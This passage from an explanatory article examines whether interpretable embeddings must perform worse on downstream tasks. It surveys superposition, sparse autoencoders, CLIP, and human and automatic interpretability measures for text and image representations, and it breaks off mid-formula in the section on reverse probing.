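# The trade-off between interpretability and downstream performance in learned representations

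## What an interpretable representation is, and what a trade-off would mean

A learned representation, or embedding, is a list of numbers that a machine-learning model computes for an input such as a text or an image. Other systems then use the list in place of the input, and these uses are called downstream tasks. For example, a search engine can rank documents by how close their embeddings are to the query's, and a classifier can learn to sort images from their embeddings alone. Each position in the list is a dimension, and a dimension is interpretable if a person can state what its value means. Researchers disagree about whether embeddings with interpretable dimensions must do worse on downstream tasks, partly because they use "trade-off" for several different claims.

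*Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) represents the sentence "A study shows that exercise is good for health" by its answers to three yes/no questions: whether the text is about health, whether it is about politics, and whether it describes research. The embedding is [1, 0, 1]. If another text has the embedding [1, 0, 0], a reader can see that both are about health but only the first describes research. Working systems of this kind use thousands of questions, but each dimension still has a plain meaning.

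A conventional model turns the same sentence into a dense embedding, a list of hundreds of decimal numbers such as [0.12, −0.48, 0.07, …], nearly all nonzero. Individual dimensions usually mean nothing to a reader. Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) showed this in *SPINE* for two widely used sets of word embeddings, GloVe and word2vec. They took the dimensions on which "mathematics" has its most extreme values and listed the other words with extreme values there. One GloVe dimension gave "robes", "tito", "aviation", "backward" and "dioceses", and one word2vec dimension gave "leukemia", "enterprises", "wingspan", "info" and "booker".

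### How downstream performance is scored

For text, most of the scores follow the definitions that Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues (2022), in *MTEB*, set out for a benchmark of 58 datasets. Five scores matter most here:

- Linear-probe accuracy is the share of new inputs that a simple linear classifier labels correctly after training on frozen embeddings.
- Zero-shot accuracy is the share of images labelled correctly when the system just picks the class whose name has the closest embedding, with no labelled training examples.
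- Spearman correlation measures how well the embeddings rank pairs of sentences by similarity, with human ratings as the reference.
- nDCG@10 measures retrieval: it is high when the relevant documents stand near the top of the first ten results.
- V-measure compares the groups that a clustering algorithm finds in the embeddings with the true categories.

The choice of score can determine whether a performance loss appears. In the comparison by Muennighoff and colleagues, a supervised model named SimCSE beat GloVe by about 17 points on sentence similarity (79.1 against 61.9) but by only 0.2 points on retrieval (21.8 against 21.6). No model came first on every task. An interpretable embedding that matches a dense one on similarity may therefore fall well short on retrieval.

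### Why dense dimensions are hard to read

One reason is that ordinary training does not favour readable axes. Suppose a two-dimensional embedding has one axis for "health" and one for "research", so that a pure health text sits at (1, 0) and a pure research text at (0, 1). Rotating the space by 45 degrees moves the texts to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), so both dimensions now mix both concepts. The angles between embeddings stay the same, so cosine similarity, the usual measure of closeness, does not change, and a linear probe can adjust its weights to compensate. More generally, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that if any invertible linear map is applied to word embeddings and its inverse to the weights that follow, the model behaves identically. They contrast this with layers that apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, where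 the axes differ from other directions and training somewhat favours lining concepts up with them.

Rotation alone would not force a trade-off, because one could make the representation readable by finding the right rotation and undoing it. The second reason is more serious. A network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. A space of *n* dimensions can hold at most *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network can assign one such direction to each concept, but this causes some interference, meaning that an active concept slightly disturbs the reading of others.

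Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this with a very small network that had to store and recover five concepts of unequal importance using two dimensions. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones on separate axes and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a concept at full strength produces a false reading of about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) along each neighbour. The arrangement works because rare concepts seldom occur together and the network's nonlinear output step can filter out small false readings.

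The result is polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated concepts. These units do not prove superposition, because a rotation can also produce them, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. They therefore define superposition as representing concepts along overlapping directions from which a decoder can still recover each one. The difference matters for the trade-off because under superposition no rotation will give every concept its own axis. Getting one concept per dimension then requires either discarding concepts, as the toy network did when it kept two out of five, or adding dimensions. How far this carries over to large networks is uncertain, and Elhage and colleagues themselves call it very unclear.

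### Sparse autoencoders and CLIP

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that adds dimensions, rewriting a dense embedding as a longer list in which only a few entries are active (non-zero). The encoder computes this list *z* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*) from the dense embedding *x*, where *f* sets many entries to zero. The decoder then computes *x̂* = *Vz* + *c*, an approximation of *x*. Training reduces the squared difference between *x* and *x̂* while keeping the number or size of the active entries low. The hope is that the best way to describe an input with few entries is to use one entry per concept.

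Subramanian and colleagues applied an early version to word embeddings, expanding 300 dimensions to 1,000. Afterwards, one of the strongest dimensions for "mathematics" had "mathematical", "equations", "theory" and "quantum" as its top words. Nobody chose that meaning in advance, as someone does when writing a yes/no question. The dimensions of an SAE come without names, so someone has to work out each meaning from the inputs that activate it, and may get it wrong. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

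Much of the work on images concerns CLIP, a type of model from OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021). CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. Each training step takes a batch of *N* images with their captions and raises the cosine similarity of the *N* true pairs while lowering that of the *N*² − *N* mismatched pairs. Training on 400 million pairs puts images and phrases in one shared space, so CLIP can classify an image zero-shot by embedding the class names and choosing the one nearest to the image. On the ImageNet benchmark, CLIP equalled the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images on which ResNet-50 had trained. CLIP's embeddings are dense, so they are hard to interpret for the same reason as those of text models.

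### Where the expectation of a trade-off comes from

The expectation of a trade-off is older than modern embeddings. In the much-cited essay *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) wrote that in prediction "accuracy and simplicity (interpretability) are in conflict". Breiman compared single decision trees, which a person can follow from question to question, with random forests, which combine the votes of 50 or 100 trees. On a letter-recognition task, the tree misclassified 12.4% of test cases and the forest 3.4%. On a diabetes dataset the gap was small, 25.3% against 24.2%. Breiman graded trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and forests F and A+. Breiman advised seeking accuracy first and understanding afterwards, arguing that the purpose of a model is to provide reliable information and that a complex model can do this.

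In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) called it a myth that this trade-off is necessary. Rudin argued that simple and complex classifiers often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. But reading the models exposed faults in the data, and correcting those faults improved the predictions considerably.

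In a later essay, *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) adds a theoretical argument based on Breiman's observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. If the set of good models is large, it probably contains a simple one. Noise in the outcomes makes the set large, so the argument applies mainly to noisy problems. Rudin classes vision and language as problems with little noise, and grants that very complex networks dominate both.

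Embeddings are used mostly in those fields. Rudin's argument from structured data also starts with features that already have meaning, whereas an embedding model has to produce its features from pixels or words. The argument therefore weakens the general presumption of a trade-off but doesn't settle whether one exists for embeddings, although Rudin holds that vision models can gain some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. *Improving Explanations* (2026) describes the trade-off as contentious and mentions the lack of objective measures of interpretability. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) still treat a conflict between interpretability and performance as the prevailing assumption, and they set out to refute it.

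### Four meanings of "trade-off"

The most modest claim is that raising a single method's interpretability setting lowers its performance, which one can test by varying the setting and plotting the results. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024) found such a decline in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* when they made their question-answering system stricter about what counts as a "yes". In *Rectified LpJEPA* (2026), which trains image embeddings with an adjustable share of zeros, accuracy falls slowly at first and drops sharply only when about 95% of the entries are zero. But Rudin points out that one can always create a trade-off by removing parts of a complex model. A method that shows this decline can also still outperform its rivals. Subramanian and colleagues got worse downstream results when they aimed for the most coherent dimensions, yet the version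 they chose beat the original dense embeddings on their set of tasks.

A different claim is that, among the models people have built so far, the better performers are less readable. Surveys that score many models on both performance and readability provide evidence on this. They are useful to someone choosing a model today, but they are weak evidence about causes, because models also differ in age, size and training data. For example, performance on the MTEB benchmark rises strongly with model size, so a small, readable model would score badly even if readability had no effect. Rudin asks whether it would be fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and blame interpretability for the difference.

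A stronger claim is that the Pareto frontier slopes downward for a given embedding size and a given budget of data and computation. The frontier is the set of best available compromises, where neither interpretability nor performance can rise unless the other falls. Testing this claim requires comparing well-tuned methods that match on embedding size, data and computation. Experiments can only show the best compromises found so far, and a new method can improve on them. Oda and colleagues did so for question-based text embeddings by computing similarity from detailed questions but explaining it with fewer, broader ones. This left performance unchanged and gave people less to read. The frontier moved outward but still sloped downward, because better performance within their method still required more reading.

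A trade-off is fundamental only if the frontier slopes downward at every size and budget. Establishing that takes a proof whose assumptions fit real data, or at least a gap that persists as models grow. Failed attempts are not enough, because a larger model might succeed. An interpretable embedding that matched the best dense ones on every task would refute the claim. Qin and colleagues have a partial example, a sparse version of CLIP that equals its dense counterpart on zero-shot classification but trails it in retrieval. The sparse embedding is 72 times as wide, so the result doesn't settle whether the frontier slopes downward at a fixed size.

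*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) proves that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) cannot have the most efficient code, the most accurate reconstruction and the purest dimensions all at once. Under stricter assumptions, an SAE with one concept per dimension needs a less efficient code to reconstruct equally well. With a fixed budget for the code, its reconstruction would therefore be less accurate, though a larger budget might make up the difference. The result concerns reconstruction, which is not the same as downstream performance.

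Superposition also suggests that the performance loss depends on the representation's size, since it arises from a shortage of dimensions. A loss that persisted at any size would need another cause, which may be a useful property that no person can name. Elhage and colleagues allow for such properties when they discuss what counts as a feature. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and might rely on some chemical structure that people do not at first understand. Extra dimensions could give that structure its own axis, but people could not interpret the axis until chemists worked out what the structure was.

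## How interpretability is measured for text embeddings

The most direct way to find out whether people can state what a dimension means is to test them. Such experiments are slow and expensive, so researchers have also developed automatic scores meant to predict the results. Most of these measurements cover one dimension at a time, but a text may have hundreds of active dimensions, so some researchers count how many a person has to read.

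### Word intrusion

The standard test with people is word intrusion. It comes from research on topic models, which extract themes from documents and represent each as a ranked list of words. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) mixed an intruder, a word that didn't belong, into a topic's top five words and asked people to find it. Most people easily spot "apple" in "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". They can only guess with "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire", because no theme connects the words.

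Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell brought the test to word embeddings in 2012. A dimension takes the place of the topic, and the words with the highest values on it take the place of the topic's top words. Subramanian and colleagues used a five-word version for their sparse embeddings:

1. Take the four words with the highest values on the dimension.
2. Choose at random an intruder that ranks in the bottom half on this dimension but in the top 10% on at least one other.
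3. Shuffle the five words and ask three people which one does not belong.
4. Count a success if the majority picks the intruder. If all three answers differ, choose one of them at random.

The score is the share of tested dimensions for which people correctly identify the intruder word. The intruder has to rank high on another dimension because people might otherwise pick it out just for being rare.

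For example, one of their dimensions has "browser", "app", "downloads" and "iphone" among its top words, and another has "doctorate", "professor" and "sociology". Suppose "sociology" ranks low on the browser dimension. The test could then ask for the intruder in "downloads, sociology, iphone, browser, app", and almost anyone would find it. If "sociology" is instead placed among "ore", "greens", "badminton" and "hymns", which are top words of a dense word2vec dimension, there is no basis for picking it out. Random guessing is right 20% of the time with five words and about 17% in the original six-word version, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

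The scores can be roughly corrected for guessing. If people recognise the intruder on a share *k* of the dimensions and guess on the rest, the expected score is *k* + 0.2(1 − *k*), so a score of 60% means they recognised it on only about half of the dimensions. Dense GloVe embeddings scored 23% in this test, barely above the 20% expected from guessing alone, while the sparse version scored 68%.

Raters sometimes agree on a wrong answer rather than guessing. One topic in the study by Chang and colleagues had the top words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". The topic is plainly politics, but 87.5% of the raters chose "taxis", a genuine top word, instead of the real intruder. A single stray word can lower a dimension's score below chance even when a reader could easily name the dimension.

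The choice of intruder also affects the result. Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, gave the five-word test to philosophy students, using topics from philosophy-of-science journals. The students found the intruder less often when it was close in meaning to the top words, though the correlation was weak (−0.145). Some methods had drawn harder intruders than others, but correcting for this did not change the ranking of the six methods.

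A more basic limitation is that the test covers only four words out of a vocabulary of thousands. A dimension could have four animals at the top and unrelated words below them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, looked further down the ranking, using dimensions from SAEs trained on the internal activations of a small language model. They replaced the words with short passages, four that activate the dimension about equally strongly and one intruder that does not activate it. Serving as raters themselves, they found the intruder 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time on the strongest activations. Accuracy was lower on weak activations but stayed well above the 20% expected from guessing.

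Paulo and Belrose then gave a language model a variant of the task in which all five passages activated the dimension, one of them at a different strength. If a dimension simply marked the presence of one concept, strength should make no difference and accuracy should stay near chance. The model reached 51% when four passages came from the strongest tenth of activations and the fifth from the weakest. They conclude that most of these dimensions cannot be both monosemantic and simply on or off. A label based on the top examples may therefore be wrong for the weaker ones.

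Word intrusion tests provided early evidence for a trade-off. Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model, and the kind that was generally best at predicting the words of unseen documents had the least readable topics. But the gap could partly reflect the test. Chang and colleagues suggest that, because this model allows topics to be correlated, the intruder may come from a closely related topic and so be harder to spot.

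### Automatic substitutes for human raters

The most common substitute is topic coherence, which is high when a dimension's top words often occur together in some large reference collection of text. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, describe the usual formula, normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). For two words *a* and *b* it is

log[*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))] / −log *P*(*a*, *b*),

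where *P*(*a*) is the share of text windows that contain *a*, and *P*(*a*, *b*) is the share that contain both words. A window may be as short as ten words. Suppose each word occurs in 1% of windows. If they were unrelated, they would meet in 0.01% of windows and score 0. If they meet in 0.5%, they score 0.74. The coherence of a dimension combines the scores of all pairs of its top words.

Earlier studies had found that coherence agreed fairly well with human judgments, and it largely replaced those judgments. Hoyle and colleagues reviewed forty papers on neural topic models, all of which claimed better topics than a rival, and found no systematic human evaluation in any of them. When they ran human tests on three models, coherence scores favoured one model where human judgments did not. Their examples suggest that this is partly because specialist words often occur together, which raises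 coherence but doesn't make the words easier for most people to recognise. The topic "spore, basidia, spores, mycologist, hyphae" scores 0.456, while "album, band, music, song, released" scores 0.285.

Coherence and intrusion scores disagreed more sharply in the study by Prouteau and colleagues. Of the six methods, Top2Vec had the highest coherence but the lowest intrusion score, 69%. BERTopic had the second-lowest coherence and the highest intrusion score, 90%. The study used a different coherence formula and a specialised collection, and its confidence intervals are wide, so it does not show that coherence fails to track readability everywhere. It does mean that higher coherence alone is weak evidence of better readability. Subramanian and colleagues used coherence more safely, to choose settings for their embeddings, and had people do the final evaluation.

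Another shortcut approximates the word intrusion test using distances between words. *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) divides the distance between the intruder and the top words by the distance among the top words themselves. The ratio should be high for the top words "windows, os, unix, linux, microsoft" and the intruder "waterskiing". In *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017), Şenel, Utlu and colleagues object to measures computed from the embeddings alone, because such measures may not match how people group words.

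Şenel and colleagues instead compare each dimension with categories that people have made. Their dataset, SEMCAT, sorts more than 6,500 words into 110 categories such as cooking, metals and geography. For a category *S* with *n* words, the score of a dimension is

100 × |*S* ∩ *V*(λ*n*)| / *n*,

where *V*(λ*n*) is the set of the λ*n* highest-ranked words on the dimension. They recommend λ = 5. For a category of 20 words, one therefore checks the top 100 words of the dimension, and if 12 of the 20 are there, the score is 60. One repeats this for the lowest-ranked words, since a dense dimension can carry meaning at its negative end, and for every category. The dimension keeps its best result, and the embedding's score is the average over its dimensions.

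Keeping the best result means that luck alone produces a score above zero. An average SEMCAT category has 91 words, so checking 455 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 should find about 0.9% of the category by chance. The best match across 110 categories and both ends of a dimension is higher, and embeddings made of random numbers scored 5.1. GloVe scored 12.0, only 6.9 points more than the random embeddings. An embedding that Şenel and colleagues built from the SEMCAT categories scored 71.3, but this comparison is partly circular because the same categories were used to define its dimensions and to test them.

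The score also depends on the list of categories. Using 30 categories instead of 110 lowered the category-built embedding's score to 38.9, although the embedding itself had not changed. People can group words in ways that a list may not include. Şenel and colleagues give the example of sun, lemon and honey, which share a colour. A dimension for yellow things would score badly if the list had no such category. A dimension that covered only dog breeds would also score badly if the nearest category was all animals, because the score is a share of the whole category.

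### Descriptions written and tested by language models

Word lists are of little use for dimensions that respond to whole passages, as many SAE dimensions do. Researchers commonly score such dimensions with two language models. One receives passages that activate the dimension and writes a short description of what they have in common. The other receives the description and new passages, and predicts which will activate the dimension. Accurate predictions give the dimension a high score. *C²R* (2026) evaluates SAEs this way and has human annotators do the same tasks for comparison.

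Paulo and Belrose describe several forms of the prediction step. In simulation, the second model predicts how strongly the dimension activates at a particular word, which takes a lot of compute and a fairly large model. In detection, it predicts only whether the dimension activates anywhere in the passage, and in fuzzing, only whether it activates at one highlighted word.

Paulo and Belrose criticise the approach because a dimension may score low only because its description is poor. Different prompts can change the result, and people may recognise a pattern that they cannot put into a sentence. A description that scores high because it sorts passages well may still leave out much of the information in the dimension's exact values, and a downstream task may need that information. In earlier work, Paulo and Belrose tried running a language model with activations predicted from descriptions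 in place of the true ones, and they report mostly negative results.

They therefore skip the description and give the language model the intruder test directly. On 56 dimensions, the model's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. The model mostly did worse than the people, which suggests that it was not relying on patterns too convoluted for a person to see. *Contextualized Topic Coherence Metrics* (2023) has a looser variant in which a chatbot names a topic in one word and lists the words that do not fit. If it lists two words out of ten, the topic scores 0.8. This variant has no planted intruder, so there is no correct answer to check the chatbot against.

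### Measures for a whole vector

An embedding could do well on all of these tests and still be unreadable in practice, because understanding a single text might mean reading hundreds of individually clear dimensions. *Sparser is better* (Guillot, Prouteau and Dugué, 2023) defines vector-level interpretability as a speaker's capacity to make sense of all the active dimensions of a word together. The simplest measure of it is the number of active dimensions.

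They propose a target of about ten, based on two kinds of psychological experiment. When people list the properties of a thing, they name only a few. In an example from Subramanian and colleagues, someone describing Pittsburgh might mention its erratic weather and large bridges but not its lack of a Statue of Liberty. Experiments on short-term memory, including George Miller's 1956 work, suggest a similar limit on how many items people can retain. The argument is only an analogy, since a person reading a list on a screen does not have to memorise it. Guillot and colleagues acknowledge that no one has yet designed a test of whether speakers can make sense of such vectors.

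For text embeddings, what people often want to understand is why two texts count as similar. Sun and colleagues measure the effort this takes as cognitive load, adapting an idea from research on visual explanations, where Abdul and colleagues had counted the chunks of information that a viewer must process. For two binary embeddings *u* and *v*, the cognitive load is the inner product

⟨*u*, *v*⟩ = Σ *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ.

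Each term is 1 if both texts have a "yes" on that question and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of shared "yes" answers.

Sun and colleagues give the example of two medical papers, one on cocoa and cognitive function in elderly people and the other on dark chocolate and blood pressure. Six of the questions and answers are:

| Question | Cocoa paper | Chocolate paper | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
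| Is it intended for educational purposes? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Does it use data from human participants? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Is it related to personal health or well-being? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Does it focus on the effects of a specific disease? | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Does it aim to understand or treat neurological conditions? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is the method in line with scientific standards? | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The cognitive load for these six questions is 4. Each paper has five "yes" answers, so the cosine similarity is 4 / (√5 × √5) = 0.8. The load counts the four questions that raise the similarity but leaves out the two on which the papers differ. Someone who wants to know why the similarity is 0.8 and not 1 has to read those two as well.

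Cognitive load also depends on which texts are compared, since similar texts share more answers. Two methods' loads are therefore comparable only when measured on the same pairs of texts. A lower load does not always mean better interpretability, because an embedding with "no" for every answer would have a load of zero and explain nothing.

The load also doesn't depend on whether the answers are true. To save money, Sun and colleagues trained a small model to predict a large language model's answers, and the two agreed 96% of the time. If that rate held across 10,000 questions, about 400 answers per text would differ from the large model's, which can itself be wrong. For comparison, the average load they report for pairs of sentences is 449. A person could therefore read every shared "yes" and still get a partly false explanation. Every question also adds the same amount to the load, however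 hard it is to understand. "Is there an emphasis on the importance of variables?", another question from the same example, is much vaguer than the one about human participants.

### When the measures disagree

An embedding can score well as a whole even if its individual dimensions are meaningless. Guillot and colleagues reduced embeddings, including dense word2vec embeddings, to at most ten active dimensions by keeping the ten largest values and setting the rest to zero. This makes the number of active dimensions ideal but does not make each dimension easier to interpret. In their word2vec embeddings, "insulin", "mint" and "oxygen" have the same strongest dimension, whose top words are "scalar", "tablespoon", "vesicular" and "dystrophy". Question-based embeddings, by contrast, have a plain question for every dimension but hundreds of shared answers to read.

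In the extreme case, an embedding has one dimension per vocabulary word, and each word activates only its own dimension. Subramanian and colleagues describe such vectors as highly interpretable but poor for downstream tasks. Each dimension has an obvious label, but the embedding would fail word intrusion because only one word has a non-zero value on each dimension, so the other three "top" words would be arbitrary.

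Word intrusion also doesn't measure whether the dimensions differ from one another. An embedding with a thousand dimensions that all meant "sport" could get a perfect score. Prouteau and colleagues designed a test for this, in which people see eight words and decide whether they come from one topic or from two similar ones. Top2Vec, which scored worst of the six methods on word intrusion, scored best on this test. However, the raters agreed with each other much less than they did on word intrusion, so the new test is less reliable.

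## How interpretability is measured for image representations

The images that activate a dimension of an image model most strongly are the counterpart of a dimension's top words in a text model. Images are harder to interpret than words because each one shows many things at once. If a dimension's top images all show dogs on grass, it may respond to dogs, fur, grass or the colour green.

Some researchers test whether people can work out what a dimension responds to. Others compare its responses with human labels for the images, or measure how well a classifier does when given only named concepts. Much of this work concerns units, the individual outputs of a layer inside a network, but most of the methods also apply to the dimensions of a final embedding.

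### Tests of whether people understand a feature

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, introduced a test in which people predict how a unit responds to new images. For each unit, the experimenter does the following:

1. Show nine reference images that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly.
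2. Show two new images, one from each extreme of the unit's activations.
3. Ask which of the two activates the unit strongly.

On a network called GoogLeNet, people chose correctly 92% of the time when the references were photographs and 82% of the time when they were synthetic images, which an algorithm had generated to activate the unit as strongly or as weakly as possible. Without references, people were close to the 50% expected from guessing. They tended to do better when they saw weakly activating images as well as strongly activating ones, and three participants said the weakly activating images had been important to their decisions. Borowski and colleagues write that people's correct choices often surprised them.

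In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the test to compare nine networks. A unit's interpretability score is the share of correct answers from 30 people, and a network's score is the average over 84 randomly chosen units. They estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000.

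The scores come from easy cases, because the two new images are taken from the ends of the unit's activation range. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme images, from the 99th percentile of activations, accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic references it was close to chance. People may therefore recognise the images that activate a unit most without understanding how it responds to other images.

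Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that people can pass the test by elimination, which is a more serious flaw. In one of their examples, the weakly activating references show that the unit does not respond to corn, so someone can rule out a new image of corn without knowing what the unit does respond to.

To see how much this matters, they replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These images reveal little or nothing about what the unit responds to, so accuracy should have fallen to chance, 50%. Instead it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (a newer type of network). Because these baselines differ, the networks' raw scores are not comparable. ResNet-50 scored higher in the original test, 83% to 80%, but ViT-B/32 was further above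 its own baseline, by 27 points to ResNet-50's 23.

However, the reversal depends on the method of correction. Subtracting the baseline ignores the fact that a network with a higher baseline has a smaller gap between it and a perfect score. The correction for guessing described above for word intrusion divides by that gap, which gives 23/40 for ResNet-50 and 27/46.4 for ViT-B/32, or about 58% for each. The control experiment therefore shows that the original ranking is unreliable, but it does not establish the opposite one.

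#### Localizability and semanticity

Colin and colleagues replace the choice between two images with two tasks that participants cannot solve by elimination. They use these tasks on features, which are the dimensions of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on each network, because a network's own units are often polysemantic. For each of 559 images, they test the three features that contribute most to the network's classification. Participants see a synthetic image and nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, along with heatmaps showing where it is active in each photograph.

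Localizability measures whether people can tell where a feature fires. Participants click on the place in a new photograph where they expect to find it. The score comes from a heatmap of that photograph, made with a method called RISE, which hides random parts of an image and records how the activation changes. Let *p* be the share of pixels whose heatmap value is no higher than the value at the click, and let *m* be the same share for the heatmap's mean value. The score is

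*s* = 0.5 × *p* / *m* if *p* < *m*, and

*s* = 0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *m*) / (1 − *m*) otherwise.

Suppose a feature fires in a small area, so that 80% of the pixels lie below the mean. A click at the 95th percentile scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.2 = 0.875, and a click at the 40th percentile scores 0.25.

Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but 0.5 is the score for clicking on a point of average activation, not for clicking at random. Random clicks would average 0.75 − 0.5*m*, which is 0.5 if half the pixels lie below the mean but only 0.35 in the example above. The formula therefore penalizes features that fire in small areas, and the baseline can still differ between networks.

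The result also depends on the heatmap method. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks with a different one, the ranking of their six networks stayed broadly similar, but one network fell from second place to fourth.

Semanticity measures whether people can say what a feature represents. Participants write a short description and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues then compute two scores:

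- Plausibility is the average cosine similarity, in CLIP's shared space, between the description and the most active part of each of the nine photographs. Scores run from 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions paired with images from other features average 0.19.
- Agreement is the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, according to a text embedding model.

Agreement can be high even when a description is wrong, for example if everyone describes a feature as "dogs" when it responds to grass. Plausibility should catch some of these errors, but it relies on CLIP for scoring, and CLIP is also one of the networks being tested. Colin and colleagues repeated the scoring with six other image-text models and got similar results, with correlations from 0.74 to 0.94.

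Both tasks measure features that an SAE has extracted, so a network's score depends partly on its SAE. Colin and colleagues trained a second SAE for each network from a different random start, and between 50% and 84% of the original features had a close counterpart in the second SAE. Counting only those features changed a network's localizability by at most 3.3 points out of 100.

#### Clarity, an automatic substitute

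Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, propose a score that needs no participants. They take the images that activate a unit most strongly, crop them to the relevant part, and embed them with a separate model such as CLIP. If the resulting embeddings are *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ, the unit's Clarity is their average pairwise similarity:

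Clarity = [1 / (*n*(*n* − 1))] Σ cos(*v*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ), summed over all *i* ≠ *j*.

Suppose a unit's top images are two cats and two cars. Images of the same kind have a similarity of 0.9, and images of different kinds have a similarity of 0.4. Two of the six pairs are of the same kind, so Clarity is (2 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.4)/6 ≈ 0.57.

A low Clarity score can mean that a unit responds to two clear concepts or to one vague one. Dreyer and colleagues therefore add a polysemanticity score. They split the images into two clusters, add up the embeddings in each, and subtract the cosine similarity of the two sums from 1. The cat-and-car unit scores 0.58. If all six pairs of images were equally similar, at 0.57, Clarity would be the same but polysemanticity would be about 0.28. Dreyer and colleagues also measure redundancy, the average similarity between each unit and its nearest neighbour.

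In studies with more than 218 participants, these scores correlated with human judgments at above 0.74. But Clarity is low for abstract concepts, whose images may look unrelated at first, even if a person could name the concept after some thought.

Qin and colleagues use Clarity to score whole embeddings, averaging it over every dimension that at least two images activate. They include every image with an activation above 0.001, whereas Dreyer and colleagues include only the most strongly activating images, so the two sets of values are not comparable. Raw values also need to be compared with a baseline, which for ImageNet is already 0.485 in the space Qin and colleagues use. That space comes from OpenAI's original CLIP, so a dimension scores higher when it groups images that CLIP places close together, which may favour other CLIP-type models.

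### Comparison with labelled concepts

Clarity measures whether a unit's images have something in common, but not what it is. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) identify the concept by comparing each unit with a fixed list of concepts. They merged several collections of labelled images into a dataset called Broden, which covers 584 kinds of object, 468 scenes, 234 parts of objects, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Most labels mark the exact pixels where a concept appears.

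The method applies to convolutional networks, in which each unit produces a grid of activations, one for each region of the image. It has four steps:

1. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations in the dataset.
2. Enlarge each grid to the size of the image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
3. For each concept, compare the marked pixels *M* with the labelled pixels *L* by computing the intersection over union, IoU = Σ|*M* ∩ *L*| / Σ|*M* ∪ *L*|, where the sums run over the images.
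4. If the highest IoU exceeds 0.04, count the unit as a detector for that concept.

Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 3,000, and 400 pixels are in both sets. The intersection over union (IoU) is 400/3,600 = 0.11, so the unit counts as a lamp detector even though 60% of the pixels it marks are not lamps. The cutoff is lenient, since two regions of equal size need to overlap by only 8%, but that is still far more than the roughly 0.5% expected by chance. Bau and colleagues report that other cutoffs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

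A layer's score is the number of different concepts that its units detect. Unlike a word intrusion score, it does not rise when more units detect the same concept. It does favour wide layers, because they have more chances to match a concept, and it rose when Bau and colleagues tripled the width of one layer.

Bau and colleagues checked their automatic labels by asking people whether each one described most of the image regions that activated the unit. Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor first-layer result to Broden having too few suitable colours and textures.

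As with the SEMCAT categories for words, a unit scores badly if its concept is missing from the list. Colin and colleagues object more generally that matching a listed concept is not the same as being understandable.

#### Reverse probing

An embedding can group images sensibly even if no single dimension matches a concept. Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022), in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, measure this by turning the linear probe around. Reverse probing sorts the embeddings into a fixed number of clusters and trains a linear classifier to predict each image's cluster from its labels. The score is a normalised estimate of the mutual information

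*I* = *H*(cluster) − *H*(cluster | labels),

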